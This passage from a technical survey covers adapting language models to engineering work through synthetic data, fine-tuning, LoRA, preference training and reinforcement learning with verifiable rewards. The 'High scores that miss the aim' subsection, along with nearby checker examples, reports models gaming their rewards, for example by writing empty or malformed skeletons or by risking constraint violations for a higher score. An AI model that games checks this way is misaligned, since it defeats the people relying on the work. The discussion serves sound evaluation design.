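| Question-and-answer pairs | 89.6 | 52.3 | – |
| SEAL | 74.2 | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 | 83.3 |
| SPA | **91.3** | **57.0** | **86.6** |

The adapted model was Qwen2.5-7B for SQuAD and MultiHop-RAG, and Llama 3 8B for QuALITY. On MultiHop-RAG, Llama reached 88.4% with SPA and about 84% with EntiGraph or Active Reading. SEAL trains the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the adapted model answers questions correctly.

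SPA came first each time, but sometimes by a small margin. It beat Active Reading on SQuAD by about ten questions out of 974. On QuALITY it beat EntiGraph by less than a point, though its generator cost about a fiftieth as much to run. The results suggest that a handful of good prompts and a lot of text do about as well as the complicated methods.

The results also depend heavily on the type of question. On SQuAD, SPA came within 0.1 points of the same model when it was given the passages, but it used about 4,000 tokens of synthetic text for every token in the originals. Paraphrasing also did well on SQuAD, presumably because a model needs only a phrase from the passage to answer. On QuALITY, where the questions are about whole articles, the best score without the texts was 57%, compared with 86% for GPT-4 when it was given the full texts.

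### Analog circuit textbooks

Chen turned 20 textbooks on analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, into question-and-answer training examples. The books were first split into 2,690 subsections of about 2,000 tokens each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote questions about the subsections and worked out solutions, recording its reasoning. Finally, it removed faulty items and replaced phrases such as "according to Eq. (3)" with the equation itself, because the training example doesn't include the textbook's numbered equations.

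One example question is about a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor connected in parallel. The oscillation decays within an envelope proportional to $e^{-t/(2RC)}$, and the question asks when the envelope will have fallen to about 37% of its starting value. Since 37% is roughly 1/e, the exponent must equal −1, which gives t = 2RC. The wrong options include RC, which someone would get by forgetting the factor of two. The question requires more than recall because the model has to apply the formula.

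The process produced 15,310 examples. Chen then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and tested it on 1,181 multiple-choice questions about analog circuits. The model scored 68.9% before training and 71.0% after continued pre-training on the textbooks themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on the generated examples raised the score to 81.9%, and doing both raised it to 82.1%. Fine-tuning alone reached 84.6% when Chen added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the examples, scored 84.9%.

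Most of that gain may have little to do with circuits. The fine-tuning data also included 20,000 general reasoning examples from mathematics, coding and science. When Chen used only those, the model reached 79.9%, so about 70% of the improvement required no circuit examples. Qwen3-32B, a newer general model of the same size, scored 80.9% with no further training. The circuit examples did add something, but a company would have to weigh their cost against simply switching to the newer model.

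### Where generated text goes wrong

Training copies the generator's mistakes into the model. Chen checked 500 of the generated examples by hand and found factual errors or invented content in 43. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 15,310 examples would have such faults. Rewriting a document hundreds of times does not average out errors that are already in the source. If text extraction has attached a temperature limit to the wrong seal, every rewrite will repeat the mistake. Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to stick to the supplied text, which cannot help when that text is wrong. A program could confirm that every number and part code in a rewrite also occurs in the source, but it would miss a correct number attached to the wrong part and reject a legitimate result that the source doesn't state, such as 2RC.

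Lack of variety is easier to overlook because the amount of text keeps growing. SEAL led the other methods on SQuAD when each passage had only a few rewrites, but levelled off as more were added. Tang and colleagues found that a compression program could shrink SEAL's text 19-fold, against about fourfold for SPA's, which means that SEAL's generator had begun to repeat itself. Variety that suits one task may not suit another. When Tang and colleagues kept only the prompts that worked best for SQuAD, the SQuAD score rose by half a point but the QuALITY score fell.

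Many generated questions also test only whether the model remembers a sentence. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from insurance. A model may define "subrogation" correctly but fail to work out whether a policy covers a client who has an accident while hiking abroad, which requires combining several clauses.

Their method looks for such weaknesses directly. A strong model and the small model both answer a question with the contract in their prompts. Another prompt compares the two answers, and the strong model rewrites the question to widen the difference. After several rounds, the small model trains on the final questions with the strong model's answers. In a test on three commercial contracts, this raised Llama 3 8B from 69.5% to 82.7% using 96,000 tokens of training text. EntiGraph reached 79.6% with 6.7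 million tokens, and paraphrasing reached 71.9%. The test had only 491 questions, so the lead over EntiGraph is about 15 questions, but the reduction in training text is too large to be an accident of the sample. Because the strong model supplies all the answers, the small model also learns any misreadings of the contracts.

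## Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples

Several of the rewriting methods in the previous section turn documents into questions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on such pairs. The answers can be facts from a manual, but a company can also use a finished fault report or a calculation with every step written out.

### Counting only the answer

The training software joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence of tokens. It then gives every token a mask value m, which is 1 in the answer and 0 in the prompt, and calculates the loss as

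$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_{<t}\right)}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The model still takes the prompt as input, because it predicts each answer token from everything before it. But its predictions of the prompt's own tokens no longer affect the weights.

Suppose the invented question "Which seal kit does the P-40 take?" makes nine tokens and its answer makes three: "K-", "17" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and the mean is 1.03. Without the mask that excludes the question's tokens from the loss, nine of the twelve terms would measure how well the model guesses the wording of users' questions. Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop after naming the kit.

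Short answers leave the model little to learn from, so some developers give the prompt tokens a small weight in the loss instead of zero. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this on training data with short answers. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked better on tests that need long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives a possible reason: a model trained with zero weight on the prompt may struggle with new kinds of prompt. A company whose answers are mostly part numbers could easily try this.

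### What the examples teach

Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches format most easily. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 360 exercises from a university course. The trained models more reliably organised their answers under the intended headings of Solution, Method and Teaching Points. Their wording also moved closer to the reference answers. The larger model's score on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, rose by 0.087 to 0.409 out of 1. Lu and colleagues caution that neither result shows better reasoning or more accurate mathematics.

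Examples can also teach a field's vocabulary. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*ENGinius*, 2025) asked ChatGPT to explain 25 acronyms from each of four fields. It explained 86% of the medical acronyms but only 48% of those from plant construction, which means building facilities such as refineries and power stations. For example, it took NGS to mean next-generation sequencing, a laboratory technique, when plant engineers mean a natural gas system. Naming the field in the prompt raised the medical score to 100% but the plant score only to 56%, so most of the plant failures came from missing knowledge rather than ambiguity.

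In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on one task for each of four customers of Baseten, a company that adapts and hosts models. Fine-tuning raised the score on three of the tasks by 0.32 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. It added very little on the fourth, a leasing task that the base models already did well. Training on any one task also lowered the scores on the other three.

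Teaching a model when to decline is harder, because that depends on what the model has learned, which the person writing the examples can't see.

### Who writes the examples

Lu and colleagues took their exercises from textbooks and online problem sets and reviewed them by hand. They left out questions too open-ended to have one consistent answer. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the questions that most resemble design work.

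A larger model can write the examples instead. In *A Lightweight Multi-Expert Generative Language Model System for Engineering Information*, Bogachov and Zhao (2025) split a Cessna structural repair manual into its subsections and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write questions about each one. The answers were the manual's own text, such as the rule that smooth dents in a wing's fuel bay spars are negligible if they show no tears or cracks and don't pop in and out with pressure. Bogachov and Zhao then fine-tuned a separate one-billion-parameter model on each subsection, and another to pick the relevant subsection for each question. The combined system reproduced the reference text word for word about three times as often as a single model fine-tuned on all the subsections. Exact wording matters in repair procedures because a changed word can change the repair, but a search system could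 return the same subsection without any training.

O'Neill and colleagues produced their training examples in a loop. A model drafted an answer, an evaluator built with the customer graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised until the answer passed. Every example therefore met the customer's standard. The same evaluator also graded the trained model, so a high score partly shows that the model learned to satisfy this evaluator.

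The number of examples varies from 360 for the control course to 12,305 for Hitachi's support model and 93,662 for the plant construction model. Adding new examples helps. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the held-out loss by about 20% on the leasing task and 8% on a security task. One pass over 10,000 examples gave a loss 16% lower, on average, than two passes over 5,000. The loss was usually lowest after about two passes. Further passes did not reliably improve the models' work, and they made the models worse at following general instructions.

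### Low-rank adaptation

Training needs memory for several extra numbers for every weight it changes, so changing all the weights of a large model takes far more hardware than running it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which several of the studies above used, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and W′ replaces it in the adapted model. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W.

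A condenses an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction to the output. Training can change how the 16 numbers are computed and how they affect the output, but it can't make an arbitrary change to W. The software also multiplies BA by a constant and sets B to zero at the start so that training begins from exactly the base model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model at 560 GB or more for all the weights and 145 GB for LoRA at rank 16. LoRA also needs less computation. The rule of thumb for continued pre-training was six operations per parameter for each token, and LoRA skips the two that work out how to change the original weights. For an N by N matrix and rank R, *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts 3N² multiply-and-add steps for full fine-tuning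 and 2N² + 6NR for LoRA. For the matrix above, LoRA takes 33.9 million steps, about two thirds of the 50.3 million for full fine-tuning.

The trained matrices, called an adapter, usually take up only tens to hundreds of megabytes. A firm can keep one copy of the base model on its server and attach a different adapter for each plant or product line.

### What LoRA gives up

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison of LoRA with full training in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on code and on mathematics, searching for the best learning rate for each method and trying LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. After continued pre-training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. Full training had nearly matched that LoRA result,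 at 21.8%, after only 4 billion tokens. When the models were instead fine-tuned on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, and at rank 256 it matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%. On general tests, the LoRA models kept more of their earlier ability than the fully trained models after training on code, and about the same amount after training on mathematics if the rank was high.

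*LoRA Without Regret* explains much of this by how much information an adapter can store. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and training text carries roughly one bit of new information per token. A rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits, far less than 20 billion tokens of code might need. Even a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, would have room for the 2.1 million answer tokens in Hitachi's question-and-answer pairs. These estimates are crude, and having enough room doesn't mean that a model learns quickly. Still, they suggest that LoRA is a poor choice for billions of tokens of raw text and a reasonable one for a few thousand worked examples.

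When Thinking Machines stayed within these limits and applied LoRA to all the layers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. Applying it only to the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, gave worse results even with the same number of trained parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at about 33, with the best rate for LoRA near 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate will therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

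O'Neill and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning had a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 of their matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On the customers' own tasks, LoRA did as well or better. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 and very little after that. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, with 10 to 20 repeat runs for each method, in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, a gap that will rarely decide a project.

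Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning has held up less well than their finding that it learns less. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, LoRA damaged general instruction-following about as much as full fine-tuning did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods have learned the task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates.

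### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Worked examples nearly always contain some facts that are new to the model. Many researchers suspected that training on these facts teaches a model to make things up, because it rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database.

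They first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four different example questions, and collected one answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 answers with some randomness. That made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the questions into four groups:

| Group | How the base model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
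| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Right only when answers were random | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the known examples first. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Across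 all the runs, a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The measured figures were 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes, which is the same drop of 4.2 points.

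Some of the lost answers were to highly known questions, on which accuracy was 55.8% after 50 passes on unknown facts alone, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. Examples from the "maybe known" group gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones, apparently because they trained the model to produce facts it could recall only unreliably.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and got 61.8% of those right, whereas without the replacement it had answered every question. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. For a maintenance crew that is probably better, provided somebody else can answer the questions the model declines.

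Their study covered one model and short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with two Qwen models and a Llama model, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training data rose to 93% in the first pass or two, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

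Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model picks up a habit of answering without grounds, in which case any unknown fact should do the same harm. In the newer study, Kaplan and colleagues propose a different cause. They trained models to place invented towns in real countries, giving some towns realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes lowered it by no more than 4. They attribute the difference to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The same could happen with a company's new product names, which often resemble its old ones, but Kaplan and colleagues ran this test only with places.

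They also cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 by adding a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. Chen's analog circuit model, in the previous section, did best with a similar penalty. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the harm was much smaller to begin with, and accuracy on known facts ended less than three points below the base model's.

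Fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but doing so is slow and risky. Teams can instead present new facts in many wordings during continued pre-training, and use worked examples mainly to show the model how to apply them.

### Plant construction engineering

Lee and colleagues, from Hanyang University and the company JENTI, built ENGinius, a model with 14.4 billion parameters that works in Korean and English. They started from SOLAR, an open-weight model, added Korean tokens and new layers, and trained it on 46.4 billion tokens of general text, mostly Korean. For continued pre-training, they trained all the weights on 16.5 billion tokens of articles, papers, news, books and standards about plant construction. They then fine-tuned the model using LoRA at rank 16.

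About 94% of the 93,662 fine-tuning examples came from ENG-TIPS, an internet forum where engineers answer each other's questions. The set contains 29,417 question-and-answer pairs in English and exactly twice as many in Korean, so it probably holds about 29,000 exchanges, each in one English and two Korean versions. The remaining examples cover technical terms, sorting documents by discipline, multiple-choice questions, and reports on where a design departs from its contract. Lee and colleagues mixed in a general instruction dataset that they had translated into Korean. They acknowledge that forum answers can be outdated or matters of opinion, and tried to correct for this with a final round of preference training.

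They built two tests. One has 1,000 questions on piping and mechanical engineering, written by experts working with the Korea Plant Industries Association (KOPIA). The other has 80 questions in the style of the American Professional Engineer (PE) licensing exam. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in each test.

| Stage | KOPIA | PE |
|---|---|---|
| After general bilingual training | 47.7 | 40.0 |
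| After continued pre-training | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 62.1 | – |
| After preference training | 60.8 | 67.5 |

Lee and colleagues tested which examples mattered by fine-tuning three versions of the model. With continued pre-training alone, the model scored 56.5 on KOPIA in this comparison. Fine-tuning on general examples alone lowered the score to 54.5. Adding the Korean plant examples raised it to 59.9, and adding the English ones as well raised it to 62.1. General examples produced most of the gain in Chen's circuit study, but those were worked reasoning problems.

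Fine-tuning thus added five or six points, about half as much as continued pre-training did. Some of that gain may come from practice with the exam format, because Lee and colleagues designed their 1,002 multiple-choice training examples to match the tests. On the PE test, the final model scored 67.5 and GPT-4 scored 64.0, a difference of about three questions. On KOPIA, ENGinius beat Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, by only 2.1 points.

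In the separate PE scores, accuracy on calculation questions fell from 76.5% after continued pre-training to 46.5% in the final model, while scores on engineering codes and general concepts rose by 33 and 20 points. The earlier figures look like single runs and the final ones are averages, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a fall of about ten questions out of 34 is large. The model may have learned from a forum how engineers explain things and lost some of its ability to work through a calculation.

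Lee and colleagues also ran each model 20 times and averaged its five best runs, which raises every score and helps the most erratic models most. Another language model graded the answers against the reference solutions. A large company now uses ENGinius to answer engineers' questions, compare bid documents and draft letters, often with retrieval, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure how well it does these tasks. They also had limited access to the international codes that plant engineers rely on, because professional associations hold the copyright.

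## Training on preferences and on answers that can be checked

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to choose an expert's words, but its loss does not measure how bad the alternatives are. Suppose an expert's answer about the cracked lifting lug begins "Bake the electrodes", and the model gives "Bake" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that word is the same whether the other half of the probability goes to "Dry", which means nearly the same thing, or to "Wet", which would add hydrogen and make the cracking worse.

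Fine-tuning examples contain only good answers. During training the model always continues the expert's text, so it isn't trained to recover from its own bad first step. It also isn't trained to choose between two plausible plans, which is much of what engineers mean by judgement. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead adjust the model based on how good whole answers are or what happens when a program runs them.

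### Choosing between two answers

An engineer might compare these two invented replies about the lug:

- Better: "Bake the electrodes before use and keep the preheat within the limit for this steel."
- Worse: "Hydrogen causes this kind of crack and heat drives it out, so raise the preheat as far as the torch allows."

The worse reply is right about hydrogen, but following it would weaken the plate and could damage the rubber bush. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs with this loss:

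$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ is the worse one. The probability p with the subscript "ref" comes from a fixed copy of the model made before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a reply has become since training began, so it starts at 1 for both short replies and long ones, which always have low probabilities.

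At the start both logarithms are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the better reply by 4 and lowers that of the worse one by 6, the bracket equals 10. With β at 0.1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss flattens as the gap grows, so pairs the model already separates well have less effect on the weights. A larger β makes the loss flatten at a smaller gap, which keeps the model closer to the copy.

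*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for a two-step procedure in which developers trained a reward model to predict people's ratings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted rating. DPO needs no reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. But a pair records only which reply the engineer preferred, not why. If the preferred replies in a collection are usually cautious, the model may learn to sound cautious.

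Preferences can come from automated checks instead of people. For control tasks, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) ranked a model's answers by how many of the user's formal specifications each one satisfied, then used the ranking to train the model with DPO. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) made preference pairs for chip design by feeding random inputs to a generated circuit and comparing its output signals with those of a reference circuit.

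### An automotive diagnostics model

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi report what each stage of training added to a small model for diagnosing and repairing cars. They started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and continued its pre-training with one pass over 206 million tokens of automotive web text, which a larger model had cleaned and expanded. They then did supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 automotive examples written by GPT-4o and 52,000 general ones, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs on general subjects.

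The test had 876 four-option questions from practice material for the American exams that certify car mechanics.

| Training applied to Llama 3.2 3B | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Continued pre-training only | 23.5 |
| General examples only | 30.7 |
| Continued pre-training, then general examples | 37.8 |
| Automotive and general examples | 38.2 |
| Continued pre-training, then automotive and general examples | 44.4 |
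| The same, then DPO | 45.3 |
| Meta's own instruction-following version | 36.5 |

After continued pre-training alone, the model chose option C for 868 of the 876 questions, so its score doesn't show what it had learned. In pairwise comparisons of the other rows, continued pre-training added 7.1 points when general examples followed it and 6.2 when automotive examples were included. The automotive examples added about as much, 7.5 points without continued pre-training and 6.6 with it.

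DPO added eight correct answers, which could easily be chance. It also took 144 processor-hours, more than either of the other stages (118 and 47), although expanding the web text had already used 5,400. Preference training made little difference to ENGinius, the plant construction model, either. The automotive result, at least, is not a fair test of learning from engineers' preferences, because the preference pairs had nothing to do with cars. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 46.9% on the same questions with no automotive training.

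### Scoring the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it trains on, so training acts on the mistakes it actually makes. The engineering studies mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, usually eight or sixteen.
2. A checker gives each answer a score, r.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group.
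4. It adjusts the weights to make the answers that scored above average more probable and the others less so.

The comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Four answers with scores of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Their values of A are −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5, so the update gives the last answer the largest positive weight. The software also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, and usually adds a penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of this stage.

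If every answer scores zero, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. Most teams therefore fine-tune on worked examples first, until the model gets some answers right. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning helped most after eight to ten passes of this fine-tuning. After twelve or fourteen passes, the model wrote nearly identical answers each time, so there were almost no differences to compare.

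### What different checkers can verify

Verifiable rewards are scores that come from an objective test, such as whether a program passes its unit tests, rather than from a model of human preferences. Engineering has many such tests, but each covers only part of what makes an answer good.

| Checker | What it verifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program is valid code | What the program does |
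| Circuit simulator | The outputs match a reference on the inputs tried | Other inputs, or the reference itself |
| Finite-element or fluid solver | The calculation runs, settles and satisfies its equations | Loads, shapes or materials that differ from the real part |
| Building-code rules | Measurable limits, such as a 20 m escape route | Clauses that need interpretation |
| Expert checklist | The answer covers the points on the list | Anything the experts left off |
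| LLM judge | Almost any written answer, with errors | Whatever the judging model misunderstands |

Chip design has the best checkers because engineers describe digital circuits as programs, in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator can run them before anyone makes a chip. *ChipSeek* (2025) scores a design in stages, starting with syntax, then function, then power use, speed and area. A design that fails an early stage never reaches the later ones, which take more computation. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and code from DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning with automatically written test programs as the checker. The resulting model beat DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times its size, by 8.1% and 3.3% on two versions of a Verilog test.

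Checklists can score answers that no simulator can test. For the cracked weld, a list might give one mark each for identifying hydrogen, explaining the delay, treating the electrodes, keeping the plate strong and protecting the bush. A reply that would ruin the bush could still earn four marks out of five. If the other replies in its group earned three each, training would make the model more likely to give it. A checklist for such a decision should therefore give zero to any answer that breaks a hard limit, which would match the definition of a valid change in *EngIntervene*.

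### Programs that simulate physics

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, built this kind of veto into a reward for simulation code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write programs that solve the equations for flowing water, spreading chemicals and similar problems. The models first fine-tuned on 2,048 examples that used standard numerical methods. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

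$$R = V \times e^{-E/0.05} \times e^{-P/2}$$

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the error against a reference solution hidden from the model. P measures how far the program's solution departs from the physical equation, compared with how far the reference does. Leaving P aside, the reward is 0.82 for an error of 1%, 0.37 for 5% and 0.02 for 20%. Because the terms are multiplied, a program that crashes gets no reward, even if its method is sound.

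Cai and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model to test how much the accuracy term helped. Rewarding only V produced correct programs on the first try 58% of the time, and adding E raised this to 71%. "Correct" meant an error of at most 1% on the equations used in training. The full reward gave 63%, 68% and 89% for the three sizes, up from almost zero before any adaptation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, reached 24% from the same short prompts, but it could not run its code and correct it.

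Cai and colleagues also set problems with ten equations that neither training stage had included. The table shows the percentage of cases solved.

| Model | First try, fine-tuning only | First try, with reinforcement learning | Within eight tries, fine-tuning only | Within eight tries, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| 7B | 4 | 11 | 28 | 57 |
| 14B | 14 | 21 | 60 | 50 |

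The most impressive result is the 7B model's rise from 28% to 57% in how often at least one of its eight programs was right. To benefit from this, an engineer would need to know which program was right, and the test used a hidden reference solution to determine that. On its first try, the model still failed 89% of the time. Its successes were also hard to predict. After reinforcement learning, it could for the first time solve an equation for a substance that flows, spreads and reacts, but it could no longer solve the simpler case without the reaction.

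### Programs that check building rules

Shi and colleagues worked on turning clauses of Singapore's building regulations into programs that check a digital model of a building. Mistral 7B writes only a skeleton, which lists the program's parts and shows how they nest, and programmers fill in the rest. The training set had 664 clauses with skeletons taken from working programs, and the test set had 68.

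The reward is the number of parts that the generated and reference skeletons share, divided by the total number of distinct parts across the two. If the reference has parts A, B and C and the model writes A, B and D, the reward is 2/4. The checker subtracts 1 for invalid code and 3 for an answer that is far too short.

After eight passes of fine-tuning, the model's skeletons needed 25.9 edits on average to match the reference, and reinforcement learning lowered that to 22.2. Twelve passes of fine-tuning alone reached 24.4, so reinforcement learning gained about two edits over the best fine-tuned model. Skeletons from GLM-4.7, a general model with no special training, needed 23.7 edits when its prompt included two similar examples. Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of parts the model invented from 21.6 to 18.6 per skeleton. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward measures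 structure, not whether the finished program would pass the right buildings.

### High scores that miss the aim

A model trained on a score can learn to raise it in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. When Shi and colleagues removed the two penalties, the model wrote malformed code and skeletons with a single empty function. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) reports a subtler case in a model trained to write programs for optimisation problems. One version of the reward gave credit for results close to a reference result, but this credit varied so much that it masked the effect of the rule against invalid solutions. The model learned to risk breaking the constraints for a higher score.

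Some rewards miss obvious errors. *AutoFOAM* (2026) scores the set-up of simulations in OpenFOAM, a free program for calculating fluid flow. It gives 0.40 when the calculation converges, 0.10 for choosing the right solver and 0.05 for boundary conditions, which count as valid if an inlet and an outlet exist. A simulation with air entering at 20 metres per second instead of 2 could earn all of these points, provided the same solver suits both speeds. Because the points are added together, a simulation with the wrong solver loses only 0.10 for that mistake.

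In computer-aided design (CAD), where a model writes a program that draws a part, *Ortho2CAD* (2026) scores the generated solid by dividing the volume it shares with the true solid by the total volume the two occupy together. This works even for collections that contain finished shapes but no programs to imitate. But if a square plate 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick should have a single 10 mm bolt hole, a model that leaves out the hole scores 0.992, even though the plate can't be bolted to anything.

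Training with an exact checker can also fail if the training problems are too alike. *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate the forces on a beam's two supports, using a symbolic solver to mark each answer right or wrong. All 189 training beams had one load and a support at each end. On 24 new problems, the number solved on the first try rose from three (12.5%) to five (20.8%). The paper did not compare this method with fine-tuning on worked solutions.

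The trained model did better on beams with several loads, although it had not been trained on any. With the supports moved inwards, it improved at first and then got worse, although the same equations apply. Hage and Buehler conclude that it had learned solution templates instead of the principle of equilibrium. One such template would be to divide the load between the supports according to its position along the beam, which is correct for every training problem. If the supports are a tenth of the length in from each end and a load hangs from the left tip, this template gives the left support the whole load and the right support nothing. The left support actually carries 1.125 times the load, and the beam lifts off the right support unless something holds it down with an eighth of the load, so a designer who relied on the template would leave out a necessary hold-down bolt.

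The reward levelled off at around 0.8 after about 120 training examples and did not reflect the decline in the model's results on problems with moved supports and on general mathematics. By the end of training, one of its answers to a moved-support problem had the right layout but turned into meaningless words in several languages. Teams therefore need test problems that differ in structure from the training problems, so that they can use those results, instead of the reward, to choose which version of the model to keep.

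### Decisions without an automatic checker

*ReCAD* (2025) trained a model to draw parts from both precise and vague descriptions, but left the vague ones out of reinforcement learning. Several shapes could satisfy each vague description, so comparing an answer with a single reference shape would penalise other valid designs. But engineers usually start from a vague brief, and by the time a description is precise enough for this kind of checker, someone has already made most of the design decisions.

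Other decisions can be tested, but the test is too slow or expensive to use in training. Cai and colleagues' settings imply that each training run scored about 200,000 programs (512 problems, eight programs each, 50 passes). A computer can do that in a day or two, but a workshop can't weld 200,000 plates and wait two days to see whether each one cracks. Reliable records of past repairs would help, but they show only the result of the repair somebody chose, not what the alternatives would have done.

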